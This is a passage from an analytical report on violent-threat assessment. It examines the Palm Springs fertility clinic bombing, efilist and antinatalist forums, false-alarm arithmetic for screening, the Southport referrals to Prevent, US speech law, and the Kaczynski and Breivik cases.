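Over the following weeks, an account under his username posted on a forum about suicide. On 5 May it mentioned a failed suicide attempt, and on 12 May it shared a video from the YouTube channel. On 15 May, two days before the bombing, it described plans for his own death, and a follow-up mentioned "some extra drama that I probably shouldn't say haha". Of the known posts from before the attack, this follow-up comes closest to leakage. It hinted that he was holding something back but did not disclose an intent to harm anyone.

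Members of such a forum read about other people's plans to die all the time, so this one would hardly have stood out, any more than Auvinen's hints did in the Columbine group. But a reader who followed the link to the YouTube channel would have learned that a suicidal man had also been testing explosives, which was enough to justify calling the police even if he seemed likely to hurt only himself. An assessor using TRAP-18 would probably have marked pathway as present and last resort as at least possible. However, a reader of the forum knew only a username, and police would have needed the website's help to identify him.

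### Whether he had written about attacking clinics

Some coverage gave the impression that Bartkus had written about attacking a fertility clinic well before he did so. Jezebel reported that law enforcement officials had found social media accounts, a website and a YouTube account with details about explosives and a planned attack on a clinic. It did not make clear which of these mentioned the clinic, or when.

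The Justice Department's summary of the complaint does not mention an earlier post about attacking clinics. Neither did Davis in the press conference remarks reported by Ding and colleagues and the Los Angeles Times' *Palm Springs accomplice fled to Europe after supplying ingredient for bomb* (2025). According to the Los Angeles Times, the older threads on Reddit and the suicide forum show Bartkus despondent over Tinney's death. The website is the only writing known to announce an attack on a clinic, and its banner offered a recording of "my suicide & bombing of an IVF clinic". The claim of an earlier written threat is therefore unconfirmed, and it may have come from someone who mistook the website for an older post.

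The website counts as leakage only if people could open it before the attack. Data from the site indicate that Bartkus uploaded the recording at about the time of the explosion. But the FBI agent's affidavit also lists a countdown to the bombing, which would have served little purpose if it appeared only afterwards. An unnamed law enforcement official told the Associated Press that the suspect had posted writings before the blast. If so, Bartkus published his intent beforehand, but perhaps only minutes or hours before, and nobody is known to have read it in time.

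Campbell, in *What we know about the man the FBI believes bombed*, quotes the local police chief, Andy Mills, as saying two days after the bombing that people in chat rooms "had to have known, in my opinion," that Bartkus was up to something, and that they should have come forward. His criticism is well supported for the YouTube videos, which anyone could have reported. Nothing published since shows that forum members knew of a plan to attack other people. Private messages might show it, but investigators have not released any.

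### A lone actor with a partner

Detectives thought Bartkus was alone on the day of the bombing, according to CBS News' *Man charged in Palm Springs fertility clinic bombing*, and no organization had directed him. Most research would therefore count him as a lone actor, since studies such as Rose and Morrison's include people who had one or two partners.

But Davis called Park and Bartkus equal and like-minded, rather than describing Park as a mere supplier. Bilal Essayli, the chief federal prosecutor in Los Angeles, spoke of why "they" had targeted the clinic, according to Kari, who covered the press conference for the Long Beach Post. Ding and colleagues write that Davis said the men had met in antinatalist forums, but CBS News reported the same day that the FBI had not confirmed how they met. Bartkus's father called his son a follower who would go along with somebody else's idea, but he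 had not seen him for ten years, so his description is poor evidence of who led whom.

The most important question for threat assessment is how much Park knew. He paid for more of the chemical in the days before the attack and flew to Europe four days after it. He may have known what was coming, or he may have known that his friend was making explosives but not the target or the date, and panicked when he saw the news. The Justice Department's summary does not state that he knew the target or the date. A trial would have had to settle the question, because the charge requires proof that the defendant knew or intended that his help would go towards a terrorist crime. Park agreed to talk to FBI agents at the airport in New York, so they may know more than they have made public.

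If the allegations are true, Park had more evidence of the danger than anyone except the bomber, and he was among the least likely people to report it. He shared the bomber's belief, and calling the police would have exposed his own part. The offenders Rose and Morrison studied also confided mostly in people they took for sympathizers, but the FBI had agents or informants in contact with most of those offenders. Nobody has reported that the FBI had anyone in the antinatalist forums, and it had little reason to put anyone there. Davis said the movement had existed for at least ten years and this was the first violence the bureau had seen from it.

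A partner also leaves traces that a man working entirely alone does not, such as parcels and long visits. Other people could see both in this case, but they had no reason to connect them with a threat to a clinic, and only an investigation would have made the connection. The term "lone actor" therefore fits the morning of the attack better than the months before it. An assessor who hears that a person is working alone should still ask who visits him and who sends him things.

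### Nihilism or a moral claim

The day after the bombing, Davis told reporters that Bartkus had "nihilistic ideations", as OPB's *FBI says primary suspect in California fertility clinic bombing likely died* (2025) reported. The phrase encouraged people to classify the attack as nihilistic violent extremism, the label officials had begun to use for the 764 network. Davis may have meant something narrower. Mary Ellen O'Toole, the former FBI profiler who wrote the bureau's report on school shooters, told Campbell that in FBI research on past attackers the term means a preoccupation with themes such as violence, despair, hatred or the end of the world. A jihadist or a man with no cause could also have that outlook.

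By 4 June the government was describing the motive differently. According to the complaint, Bartkus acted on a "pro-mortalism, anti-natalism, and anti-pro-life ideology". The last term caused some confusion, because "pro-life" in American politics means opposed to abortion. The Intercept pointed out that Bartkus was opposed to life and was not an activist on the abortion issue.

Researchers also disagreed about whether the attack was nihilistic. An article in Lawfare, a national security publication, called Palm Springs "perhaps the purest 'nihilistic' attack to date". Baumgartner grouped it with two recent school shootings because all three attackers despaired of life and came out of obscure online subcultures. He also reported Marc-André Argentino's objection that a nihilist recognizes no objective morality, whereas an efilist claims a duty to end suffering.

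Steven Rai and Cody Zoschak of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism, agreed with Argentino in Just Security's *Setting the Record Straight on Nihilistic Violence*. They contrast Bartkus with a 16-year-old in Finland who livestreamed himself stabbing girls at a school, and whose apparent manifesto gave no motive beyond wanting to do something significant and exciting. Bartkus believed that bombing a clinic would prevent future suffering. In posts that Rai and Zoschak believe are his, he also called nihilists "sociopathic". His attack does not fit the definition of nihilistic violence in ISD's *Hybrid Extremism and Nihilistic Violence*, which is violence that comes from a misanthropic worldview and has no ideological motive.

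Bartkus fits the government's definition of nihilistic violent extremism only slightly better. The definition covers crimes in pursuit of political, social or religious goals that come mainly from hatred of society and a wish to make it collapse through indiscriminate chaos. Bartkus had a goal, but it came from a claim about suffering, and he chose his target for what it represented. Clifford (2026), in *‘Nihilistic Violent Extremism’ Isn’t a Thing*, argues that the label is contradictory because a person who believes in nothing has no social or political goal. He wants officials to drop it and classify each group by its goals.

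Argentino and his allies have the better argument about the doctrine. Bartkus himself is harder to classify, because his anger at his own existence, his grief and his wish to die all fit O'Toole's description. Rai and Zoschak themselves note that he called himself a misandrist, a hater of men, and may have hated society at large. An assessor using TRAP-18 doesn't have to choose between the two labels, because its item for a personal grievance fused with moral outrage describes Bartkus better than either.

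Writers also disagree about the philosophical terms. Baumgartner calls Bartkus a promortalist and includes involuntary death in the definition, while Pozzoli thinks that promortalism opposes harming others and that Bartkus was an efilist. Bartkus used both words for himself, so a database search for only one of them would have missed half of what he wrote.

#### What the label changes for those who sort reports

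Suppose a police analyst receives a tip about someone who writes long, reasoned posts arguing that all life should end. An analyst who has learned to look for nihilists will probably expect the gore, blackmail of children or jokes about body counts typical of 764 or of school shooters' admirers. He may find none of these and close the file. An analyst who knows efilism would recognize the argument and know that most people who make it are harmless. He would then check whether the writer has started to justify killing, has a target or has been acquiring weapons.

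The label also affects whom the police warn. Pozzoli reports that calls for violence in efilist communities are often aimed at pregnant women or anything that seems to promote reproduction. A category that includes those communities would give police a reason to talk to fertility clinics about security, whereas "nihilistic" suggests no particular target. The right help may also differ, because a person who has taken up a moral argument might listen to someone who shares its premises and rejects violence. A boy who wants status in a chat group has no such argument to discuss. Bartkus would have needed care for his suicidal thoughts whichever label he got.

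Similar mistakes have continued. After a shooting at the Islamic Center of San Diego in May 2026, CBS News and other outlets linked the attackers to nihilistic violent extremism. Clifford found that their purported 75-page manifesto mentions nihilism once, as something to fight, and that both writers called themselves neo-Nazis. Such errors also distort the statistics, because a few misclassified cases can look like a trend when the totals are small. Rai and Zoschak, for example, count at least eight incidents of mass violence linked to nihilistic subcultures in the United States in 2024.

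Even a perfect label for their beliefs would have made no difference in Palm Springs, because no report about Bartkus or Park is known to have reached anyone whose job was to sort it. The most urgent fact in such a report would have been the explosives, so it makes sense to sort a tip first by what the person is doing and then by what he believes. Bartkus also borrowed from attackers whose beliefs he did not share. Pozzoli notes that the question-and-answer format of Bartkus's website follows the writings of the man who attacked mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019, and that Bartkus presented the Sandy Hook shooter as a forerunner. An analyst who knew only the literature of efilism could have missed these signs that he identified with earlier attackers.

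### What other efilists and antinatalists said

In his recording, Bartkus quoted Gary Mosher, a New Jersey man who uses the name inmendham. Mosher denounced the bombing in a video, complaining that "a guy named Guy, that's all I knew him as", had put the whole subject in jeopardy. He told the Long Beach Post by email that "all causes have bad advocates" and that he did not encourage or incite any social violence.

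Mosher's older videos make his denial less convincing. The Long Beach Post found one in which he said that to make something go extinct, "you have to kill the generation". He added that he was not choosing violence as a first option, but the end game would require some unpleasant activity. Brian Levin, an extremism researcher, accused him of glorifying acts that he avoids himself. Someone who took the videos seriously could conclude that killing was regrettable but necessary, though this doesn't show that Mosher knew what Bartkus was planning. The FBI declined to say whether it was investigating Mosher. When he condemned the bombing, the worry he expressed was at least partly about the harm to his cause.

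Mosher's views are not typical of antinatalists. Benatar rejects violence, and the argument from consent, which Bartkus used, counts against the bombing. If it is wrong to bring people into the world without their consent, it is hard to see how it could be right to maim or kill bystanders without their consent. To justify the bombing, Bartkus would have had to argue that preventing suffering outweighs consent, which would undermine his complaint that he never consented to being born.

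Pozzoli writes that not all efilists see themselves as violent, but that several prominent ones have justified violence, played down its effects or openly called for it. Their forum, which Reddit banned after the bombing, had rules against violent speech, though he suspects that the moderators adopted them partly to avoid trouble with the company. The forum had more than 10,000 members. Apart from Bartkus and, if the allegations were true, Park, none of them is publicly known to have taken part in an attack.

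## False alarms, closed referrals and the law on speech

Reddit's efilism forum had more than 10,000 members when the company banned it after the Palm Springs bombing, and investigators have publicly linked at most two of them to an attack. An assessor looking for the next attacker in such a forum would have to pick out one or two people from thousands who share their opinions, so even a very good test would mostly flag people who would not go on to attack.

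### Screening a whole forum

Suppose 2 of a forum's 10,000 members would attack. A screen, perhaps a program that reads their posts, flags 80 percent of attackers and 5 percent of everyone else. These rates are assumed, since nobody has measured them for a forum like this one. On average, the screen would flag 1.6 attackers and about 500 harmless members, so about 1 in 313 of the people it flagged would be dangerous.

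Before the screen, the odds that a member is an attacker are about 1 to 5,000. An attacker is 16 times as likely to be flagged as a harmless member (80 percent divided by 5 percent), so a flag multiplies the odds by 16, to about 1 to 312. For half of its flags to be right, the screen would have to multiply the odds by about 5,000, which means it could wrongly flag only one or two of the 9,998 harmless members.

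Real tests are probably much less accurate than the assumed one. In Challacombe and Lucas's retrospective study of sovereign citizens, the TRAP-18 items classified 76 percent of people correctly. If the error rate was the same for violent and nonviolent people, a positive result would multiply the odds that someone was violent by about three.

The assumed base rate may also be too high. It roughly matches the rate in the efilism forum, but people are discussing that forum only because the Palm Springs bomber used it, and many forums of the same size have presumably produced no attackers. If the rate were 2 attackers per 100,000 members, only about one flagged person in 3,100 would be dangerous.

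The effect of 500 false alarms depends on how they are handled. An analyst who spent an hour on each would need about three months. If police visited all 500 people, they would question people who had only argued about philosophy, some of them suicidal, and other members would soon say less in public.

### Starting from a report

Practitioners reply that they open a case when someone reports a person, usually for saying or doing something alarming, rather than by screening membership lists. The base rate among the people they assess is therefore much higher.

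Suppose that 2 percent of reported people would attack. Of 1,000 such people, 20 would be attackers, and the same test would flag 16 of them along with 49 of the 980 others. About one in four of the 65 flagged people would be an attacker. This share is higher than before only because the starting odds are now 1 to 49 instead of 1 to 5,000.

A one-in-four chance that a flagged person would attack is high enough to justify an interview, a call to the family or a check of gun records. It is a poor basis for locking someone up, since three of every four people flagged would never have attacked. The test would also miss four of the 20 attackers.

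The practitioners' reply is right, but 2 percent may be too high. In the Virginia school study, students tried to carry out only about 3 percent of threats, and no threat led to a serious injury. If 0.2 percent of reported people would commit a serious attack, about one flagged person in 32 would be dangerous.

An assessor also has to avoid counting the same evidence twice. The remark that prompted a report already raised the starting odds, so it can't raise them again as a warning behavior. To raise the odds further, the assessor needs new evidence, such as a recent gun purchase.

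#### When a program makes the report

The practitioners' reply holds only if a person has noticed something. A program that reads every post in a forum generates the reports itself, so the base rate among the people it screens is the same as in the forum as a whole.

Britain is already testing similar tools. The Home Office's *Response to Lord Anderson's 'Lessons for Prevent' report* (2026) describes pilots that use data and analytics to find people at risk of radicalization on social media and other platforms. Officials would offer them voluntary support through Prevent, the government's program for diverting people from terrorism. The description of the pilots includes no error rates. At the assumed error rate of 5 percent, a tool that scanned a million accounts would wrongly flag about 50,000 people. By comparison, Prevent received about 66,000 referrals in the ten years to 2025.

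A scan could still work as a first step, with a human assessor checking everyone it flags. If the assessor had the same error rates as the scan but erred independently of it, about 26 of the 500 or so flagged forum members would remain, and about one in 20 of them would be dangerous. But an assessor who only reread the same posts would tend to repeat the scan's mistakes, so the second check has to use different evidence, such as purchases or what relatives have seen.

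If the program looked for the opinion that life should end, it would flag nearly everyone in an efilism forum. Far fewer members will have named a target or posted videos of homemade explosives. A scan for such conduct would be closer to a neighbor's report, although it would miss anyone who kept his preparations offline.

### Three closed referrals before Southport

An agency can reduce false alarms by demanding stronger evidence before it acts, but it will then miss more dangerous people. On 29 July 2024 Axel Rudakubana, 17, attacked a children's dance and yoga class in Southport, in northwest England. He killed three girls and tried to kill eight other children and two adults. Teachers had referred him three times to Prevent, the UK's programme to stop people becoming terrorists, and police had closed the case each time. He had no clear ideology, so he was not an extinctionist attacker,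 but police could close a referral in the same way for someone who later became one.

When someone is referred to Prevent, specially trained police officers assess the report. They can pass the case to a Channel panel, a local group from the police, council, health and social services that arranges support if the person consents. According to Political Quarterly, Prevent at first focused only on British Muslim communities, and a later government widened it to all terrorist ideologies. Its purpose was still to prevent terrorism, so it was an awkward fit for a boy who was interested in violence for its own sake.

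The Home Office's *Prevent learning review* (2025), which the department commissioned jointly with the police, sets out the three referrals.

| Referral | What the teacher reported | What Prevent officers did | Why they closed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 December 2019 (age 13) | Expelled for carrying a knife; researched American school shootings in class; asked for a picture of a severed head | Visited him and asked about his searches | 31 January 2020: very vulnerable, but no terrorism concern, and other agencies were helping |
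| 1 February 2021 (age 14) | Social media posts that led a fellow pupil to worry he was being radicalized | Read the referral and sought nothing further | 17 February 2021: posts not relevant to terrorism |
| 26 April 2021 (age 14) | Searched for "London Bomb"; intense interest in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, MI5 and the IRA | Read the referral and sought nothing further | 10 May 2021: needs met elsewhere, no terrorism concern |

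The official accounts differ on who made the second referral. The Home Office review attributes it to the school that had expelled him, while the Southport Inquiry (2026), chaired by the retired judge Sir Adrian Fulford, attributes all three referrals to his new school, The Acorns.

The first closure is the hardest to defend. Six days after that referral, the boy went back to his old school with a hockey stick and a kitchen knife, looking for a pupil he believed had bullied him. He could not reach that pupil, so he hit another at random. At a meeting on 17 December, a Prevent officer heard that he had planned to finish his victim off with the knife and did not mind going to prison. Under Fein and Vossekuil's rule on weapons, the officers should by then have presumed he was a real threat. Base rates do not excuse the closure either, because very few 13-year-olds have carried out a planned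 armed attack.

The lack of an ideology should not have excluded him. In June 2019 the Home Office and the police had told Prevent staff that people obsessed with massacres could fall within a category for "mixed, unclear and unstable" ideologies. In *The Southport Inquiry*, her statement to Parliament on 13 April 2026, Home Secretary Shabana Mahmood said officers had found him unsuitable because he had no fixed ideology, contrary to the guidance at the time. She added that the thresholds were unclear and that officers applied them inconsistently. The regional counterterrorism police, CTPNW (2025), accepted that they had missed opportunities to look further into all three referrals.

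Officials made the same mistake with the man who committed the 2021 murders in Plymouth. According to *The Prevent Counter-Terrorism Strategy After Southport*, they decided he was not a terrorism risk because he had no clear ideological motive.

The Home Office reviewer found that Prevent officers had largely followed procedure and met their deadlines, but should still have sent the boy to Channel. Officers had noted the earlier referrals each time, but Mahmood said they had judged each one separately when the risk was accumulating. Prevent Watch, a group critical of the program, calls the Home Office review's recommendations misleading in its *Prevent Learning Review*. Counting referrals can mislead, since two teachers may report the same remark, or people may report a pupil because of his religion. But each report about Rudakubana contained something new, and he had been convicted of a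 violent assault between the first report and the second.

#### What the other agencies missed

Channel might not have stopped him, because it is voluntary and his parents, especially his father, often obstructed the agencies that dealt with him. Of the more than 12,850 cases that panels have considered since 2015, fewer than half ended with the person accepting support. The Southport Inquiry therefore looked well beyond Prevent. Its most important conclusion is that no agency took responsibility for the danger he posed to other people. Police, social workers and health services passed him between them in a "merry-go-round of referrals, assessments, case-closures and 'hand-offs'".

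Each agency also lost information that others needed. The Acorns kept a record of the boy's browsing on one day in November 2019 that would have shown he was lying when he said he had only followed links from other pupils. Prevent officers did not adequately pursue the record, and no police force received it until after the attack. Many professionals attributed his violence to his autism. The Inquiry stresses that linking autism in general with violence would be wrong, but it found that in his case the condition increased the risk and that agencies treated it as an excuse.

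The best chance to stop him came on 17 March 2022, when police found him on a bus with a knife. He told them he had wanted to stab someone and had thought about using poison. The two probationary constables who dealt with the incident knew very little of his history and did not arrest him. The Inquiry concludes that officers who knew his record would have arrested him and, in all probability, searched his home. They would have found a terrorist manual on his computer and material for making a poison.

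His parents had the last chance to prevent the attack. In the week before it, they learned that he was secretly collecting weapons and still meant to attack someone, but they told nobody because they feared he would be taken into care or custody. The Inquiry found that he would not have been free to attack if they had reported this, and that the attack would very probably not have happened if suitable arrangements had been in place from December 2019. Both judgments benefit from hindsight, but the knife on the bus and what he told the police would have been alarming at the time.

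#### More referrals and more borderline cases

According to LBC's *Home Secretary vows to fix 'fundamental failings' found after Southport killings*, the government accepted all the Inquiry's recommendations for central government in July 2026. It had already changed several of the relevant rules. Guidance published in February 2026 does not require a clear ideology for a referral, and police now need a senior officer's approval to close a repeat referral. The government also plans to make it an offense to prepare a mass killing without a terrorist motive, which is not a crime in itself in Britain and was not one in Finland before the Jokela attack.

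In its second phase, the Inquiry is considering whether one agency should be responsible for young people who pose a high risk of serious harm, and whether public services should share a single risk assessment tool. It is due to make final recommendations in spring 2027.

Prevent still does not work well for children fixated on violence. The Children's Commissioner for England's *Violence-fixated children referred to Prevent, and then sent back again* (2026) reports that at least 65 percent of referrals of children from schools and colleges were sent back to the school or college. Lucas (2026) reports in *'Expanded' prevent system needed, says DfE boss* that an education department official told the Inquiry in October that the present system was "not working" for schools.

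Sending more of these cases to panels can also make decisions less consistent. The National Audit Office's *Reducing Radicalisation* (2026) found that referrals were rising and that a growing share had no clear, dominant ideology. Panels were discussing more borderline cases, which increased the risk that two councils would decide similar cases differently. The auditors also found evidence that the program helps people who receive support, but they considered it inherently difficult to prove that the program reduces terrorism.

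Without the ideology requirement, Prevent can consider a boy like Rudakubana, but also thousands of teenagers who watch violent videos and will never hurt anyone. It therefore needs another way to tell them apart, such as whether they have carried a knife and said they meant to use it. That test would have identified Rudakubana in 2019, whatever he believed.

### What American law protects

Prevent officers can respond to lawful opinions because a referral is not a punishment and support is voluntary. American police can also read public posts and ask someone to talk to them. But the First Amendment limits when the government can punish people for what they say, and it protects most statements in favor of extinction.

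The leading case on incitement is *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969). Clarence Brandenburg, a Ku Klux Klan leader, told a filmed rally that there might have to be some "revengeance" if the government kept suppressing white people. Ohio convicted him of advocating violence, and the Supreme Court overturned the conviction. It held that a state may punish someone for advocating a crime only if the speech is intended and likely to produce imminent lawless action. In *Hess v. Indiana* (1973), the court protected a demonstrator who shouted about taking the street "later", because illegal action at some indefinite future time is not imminent.

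An essay arguing that humanity should die out does not come close to meeting this test. It might not advocate a crime, since people could lawfully end humanity by having no children. Even Gary Mosher's remark about having to "kill the generation" is probably protected, because he was talking about an unspecified future and not urging anyone to act now.

In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court held that to convict someone for making threats, a state must show at least recklessness, meaning that the speaker knew there was a substantial risk that others would take his words as a threat of violence and went ahead anyway. Prosecutors do not have to prove that he intended to carry out the threat. Billy Counterman had sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a singer he had never met, some of which told her to die or implied that he was watching her. Colorado had convicted him of stalking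 without having to prove that he understood how frightening the messages were.

The law on threats therefore punishes people for making a threat, while an assessor tries to judge whether someone is dangerous. Bartkus's hint about "extra drama" on the suicide forum was not a crime, even though he posted it two days before he bombed a clinic.

| Statement | Likely position in American law | What police can do |
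|---|---|---|
| "Humanity ought to die out," in an online essay | Protected opinion | Nothing, unless there are other signs of danger |
| "Somebody should blow up a fertility clinic one day," on a forum | Probably protected, because nothing is imminent | Read the writer's public posts for signs of preparation |
| "I'm going to blow up your clinic on Friday," emailed to the clinic | Probably a punishable threat | Warn the clinic, investigate and, with enough evidence, arrest the sender |
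| The same plan, told to a friend in confidence | Leakage, but harder to prosecute as a threat | Investigate urgently and look for preparation |
| A request that a particular person help bomb a named clinic | Solicitation of a crime, which is not protected | Arrest, if the evidence shows that the request was serious |

Speech that the government cannot punish can help prove a crime. In *Wisconsin v. Mitchell* (1993), the Supreme Court allowed prosecutors to use a defendant's words as evidence of motive or intent. If police find explosives in a man's garage, prosecutors can use his essay on extinction to help show what he wanted the explosives for. The FBI's guidelines, however, forbid it to investigate anyone solely to monitor speech that the First Amendment protects. An agent therefore needs some other reason to open a case on an efilist, and a credible report of explosives or a target would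 be enough.

#### What a therapist must do

In *Tarasoff*, the California Supreme Court ruled in 1976 that a therapist who determines, or by professional standards should determine, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Depending on the case, that may mean warning the victim, calling the police or taking other steps. The case began in 1969, when Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a psychologist there that he was going to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but the psychologist could readily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain Poddar. They questioned him, thought he seemed rational and let him go. He killed Tarasoff about two months later. Nobody had warned her or her parents.

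The duty is less useful when a patient hates everyone. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a county had released a young offender who had said he would kill a child in his neighborhood, and within a day he did. The same court found that the county had no duty to warn, because he had not threatened an identifiable victim. A patient who tells his therapist that humanity should end has not identified a victim either, and may only be expressing an opinion. If he says he will bomb a particular clinic, the duty is much more likely to apply. Federal privacy rules also let a therapist alert someone who can prevent a serious and imminent threat to the public, even where state law does not require a warning.

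The *Tarasoff* duty does not extend to forum moderators, friends or relatives. Judging by Peterson and colleagues' study, friends and relatives hear of a plan far more often than therapists do.

### Banning the forum

The First Amendment binds the government but not private companies, so Reddit can remove opinions that police cannot punish. In 2019, Reddit prohibited content that "encourages, glorifies, incites, or calls for violence or physical harm" (Kelleher, 2019, *Reddit Quarantines Pro-Trump Message Board, Citing Threats to Police Officers*). That rule covered much more speech than the government can punish under the *Brandenburg* test, which usually protects people who glorify violence. Two days after the Palm Springs bombing, Reddit confirmed that it had removed the forum for breaking its policy against violence, according to Figliuzzi in *The fringe philosophy believed to have inspired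 Saturday's domestic terror attack*. Gizmodo reports that Bartkus appeared to have posted there.

Nobody appears to have studied what the forum's members did next, but research on other Reddit bans offers some evidence. In *You Can't Stay Here*, Chandrasekharan and colleagues (2017) examined Reddit's 2015 ban of two forums devoted to hatred of fat people and Black people. Many users left Reddit, and those who stayed cut their use of hate speech by at least 80 percent. The ban clearly helped Reddit, but the study cannot show what those who left did elsewhere.

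*Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro et al., 2021) examined two communities that moved to their own websites after Reddit restricted or banned them. One was made up of Donald Trump's supporters and the other of incels, men who resent women over their own lack of sexual relationships. Both communities became less active and attracted fewer newcomers, but the Trump supporters who moved showed more signs of hostility and radicalization in their posts. A ban may therefore reduce the number of people who encounter an idea while making some of those who remain more extreme. The study measured what people wrote, so it cannot show whether a ban makes an attack more or less likely.

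The main drawback of a ban for threat assessment is that fewer outsiders can see what members write. No online sympathizers are known to have reported Auvinen or Bartkus, but the Kauhajoki park worker, an outsider, found Saari's video and raised the alarm. In 2019, Media Matters, a media watchdog, drew wide attention to threats against police officers on a forum for Trump supporters by publishing screenshots of them. Outsiders could not have found the video or the threats if they had been posted in a private chat group.

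A ban also scatters the peaceful members, who might have argued against violence or noticed that someone was getting worse. It may strengthen grievances about censorship like the one Bartkus held.

The evidence is too thin to settle whether Reddit was right. A forum that repeatedly calls for killing can do harm every day it stays open, while keeping it visible helps only if someone reads it and reports what they find. In 2019, Reddit first "quarantined" the Trump forum, restricting access without removing it. That may reduce recruitment while leaving the posts where outsiders can find them. If a company decides to ban a forum, its staff can first search recent posts for anyone who has mentioned a target, a date or a weapon, and report that person to the police.

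## Capable planners who gave few warnings: Ted Kaczynski and Anders Breivik

Threat assessment starts when someone notices a signal, so it should work worst against a skilled person who lives apart from others and prepares for years. Ted Kaczynski, the American known as the Unabomber, and Anders Breivik, who killed 77 people in Norway in a single afternoon, both fit this description. Kaczynski wanted to bring down industrial society, and Breivik wanted to stop what he saw as an Islamic takeover of Europe; neither wanted human extinction. But someone who did could be just as patient, and might give other people very few signs to notice.

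### The brother who recognized an essay

Kaczynski was a mathematics professor before he moved to a cabin in Montana in the early 1970s. Between 1978 and 1995 he planted or mailed 16 bombs, which killed three people and injured 23. Time's *The Unabomber* (2013) traces his nickname to his early targets, universities and airlines. More than 150 people eventually worked full-time on the case, but in 17 years investigators found nothing that identified him.

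In 1995 Kaczynski offered to stop bombing if a major newspaper printed his 35,000-word essay against industrial society, and it appeared that September. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *When the Unabomber Was Arrested*, the FBI hoped publication would lead to the author. It did, because his younger brother David, a youth counselor in New York State, recognized the language and arguments. EBSCO's *Unabomber capture* dates David's suspicions to his reading of the essay, though in other accounts he suspected his brother earlier. David agonized for months before approaching the FBI through a lawyer in January 1996.

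David gave agents letters and other documents his brother had written. The FBI concluded from a linguistic analysis that the same person had almost certainly written the essay (FBI, 2008). That finding, together with facts about the bombings and Kaczynski's life, was enough for a search warrant, and agents arrested him on 3 April 1996.

Kaczynski's essay was not leakage, because nobody else could read it until all 16 bombs had gone off or been found. *The Warning Behaviors of Anders Breivik* (Meloy, Habermeyer and Guldimann, 2015) counts a communication as leakage only if other people knew of it, or could have known of it, before the violence. David also did not learn of a plan. He recognized a connection between a piece of writing and crimes that the police already knew about.

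If David Kaczynski had read the same arguments in 1977, he would have learned that his brother hated modern technology. That is a lawful opinion, and some readers of the essay took it seriously. Smithsonian Magazine quotes the conservative social scientist James Q. Wilson comparing the essay to the work of Rousseau and Marx, and a book version sold several thousand copies. An assessor in 1977 would have had no more reason to worry about Ted Kaczynski than about those readers.

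The distinction is less clear for the bomb that Kaczynski never sent. Agents found it in his cabin, live and ready to mail, so he had apparently not kept his side of the bargain. His offer to stop had implied that he would otherwise continue, which was closer to a direct threat than to leakage and did not reveal who he was. David's decision may well have saved the next victim, though it came too late for the earlier ones.

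David Kaczynski had asked the FBI to keep his role secret, but Dan Rather of CBS News found out. Agencies that want relatives to come forward have a practical interest in keeping promises of confidentiality, because relatives who expect to be named on the news have another reason to stay silent.

### What people could see of Breivik

On 22 July 2011 Breivik bombed the government offices in Oslo, then shot people at a Labour Party youth camp on the island of Utøya. Meloy and his colleagues found six of the eight warning behaviors in his conduct, all except novel aggression and a directly communicated threat, so by that measure he looks like an obvious case.

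Much of the evidence, however, comes from Breivik's "compendium", a document of about 1,500 pages that nobody else could read until the day of the attacks. In its diary, he described working faster and faster towards the end (energy burst). He also declared that "the time for dialogue is over" (last resort) and posed for photographs in uniforms of his own design (identification). He copied many passages from Kaczynski's essay, changing words such as "leftist" to "cultural Marxist", and compared himself to Timothy McVeigh, who bombed a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995. The compendium is also unreliable. Breivik claimed in it to have attended a London meeting of a revived order of crusading knights, but investigators found no evidence that the meeting took place.

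People close to Breivik noticed signs of fixation. His mother said that he had become more erratic and lectured her about politics continuously. His friends rarely saw him in the last months, but when they did, he talked about politics more and more, and some thought he was depressed. None of them is known to have heard of a plan. An assessor who interviewed all of them in the spring before the attacks could have marked fixation as present and most of the other items as unknown.

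Five days before the attacks, Breivik apparently posted a quotation on Twitter about how much one person with a belief can do. Meloy and colleagues do not count this as leakage, because it shows determination but no intent to harm anyone. The leakage came on the day of the attacks, when he uploaded the compendium and a video and tried to email the compendium to about 8,000 people. He timed his last entry at 12:51 pm and sent the emails later, and the bomb exploded at 3:25 pm. Even a recipient who opened the file immediately would have had less than two and a half hours to find the relevant passages and persuade the police to take them seriously. The police would still not have known where to go, because Breivik did not name his specific targets.

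A psychiatric diagnosis would have been of little use in assessing the threat Breivik posed. After his attacks, one pair of court-appointed psychiatrists diagnosed paranoid schizophrenia and a second pair diagnosed a severe personality disorder. Meloy and colleagues argue that an assessor needs to know whether a person is preparing an attack and whether his beliefs, delusional or not, give him a motive. A diagnosis is more useful later, when a team decides how to manage him.

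They also warn that hindsight may have biased their analysis and that they may have overlooked evidence against it. They think it would have been extremely difficult to distinguish Breivik from other possible threats in Norway at the time. The six items therefore show that the list can describe a man like him, but not that anyone could have used it to find him.

### The customs tip

Norway's domestic intelligence agency, the Police Security Service (PST), received Breivik's name only once before the attacks, because of a purchase. PST confirmed this in a March 2012 review of its own conduct.

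In late 2010 Norwegian customs took part in Global Shield, an international project to monitor trade in chemicals that can be used in explosives. An adviser at the customs directorate noticed that a private individual had imported goods from a Polish company. On his own initiative, he searched the register of foreign payments for the company's other Norwegian customers and found 41 people. He sent their names to PST on 3 December. Breivik was on the list for a payment of 121 kroner, the smallest on it, but the list did not show what he had bought.

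22. juli-kommisjonen (2012), the independent 22 July Commission that reviewed the attacks, traced what happened next. A PST liaison officer looked up the one importer but not the 41 customers. Meanwhile, a postal employee had told customs that he was worried about a rise in parcels of chemicals from Poland, and the civil protection directorate advised telling the police. The customs adviser forwarded that exchange to PST on 6 December.

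The chemicals were legal, and PST's managers could not agree on whether the matter deserved priority or which section should handle it. One officer had said since February that he was interested, but he needed approval from his superior, who was waiting for a decision from higher up. He got the case on 28 April 2011, nearly five months after the first email. He replied that he would be away on leave and vacation for the next ten weeks and would work on it over the summer. The documents were still waiting for him on 22 July. The commission called PST's leadership and its handling of the tip blameworthy.

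#### Whether it would have exposed him

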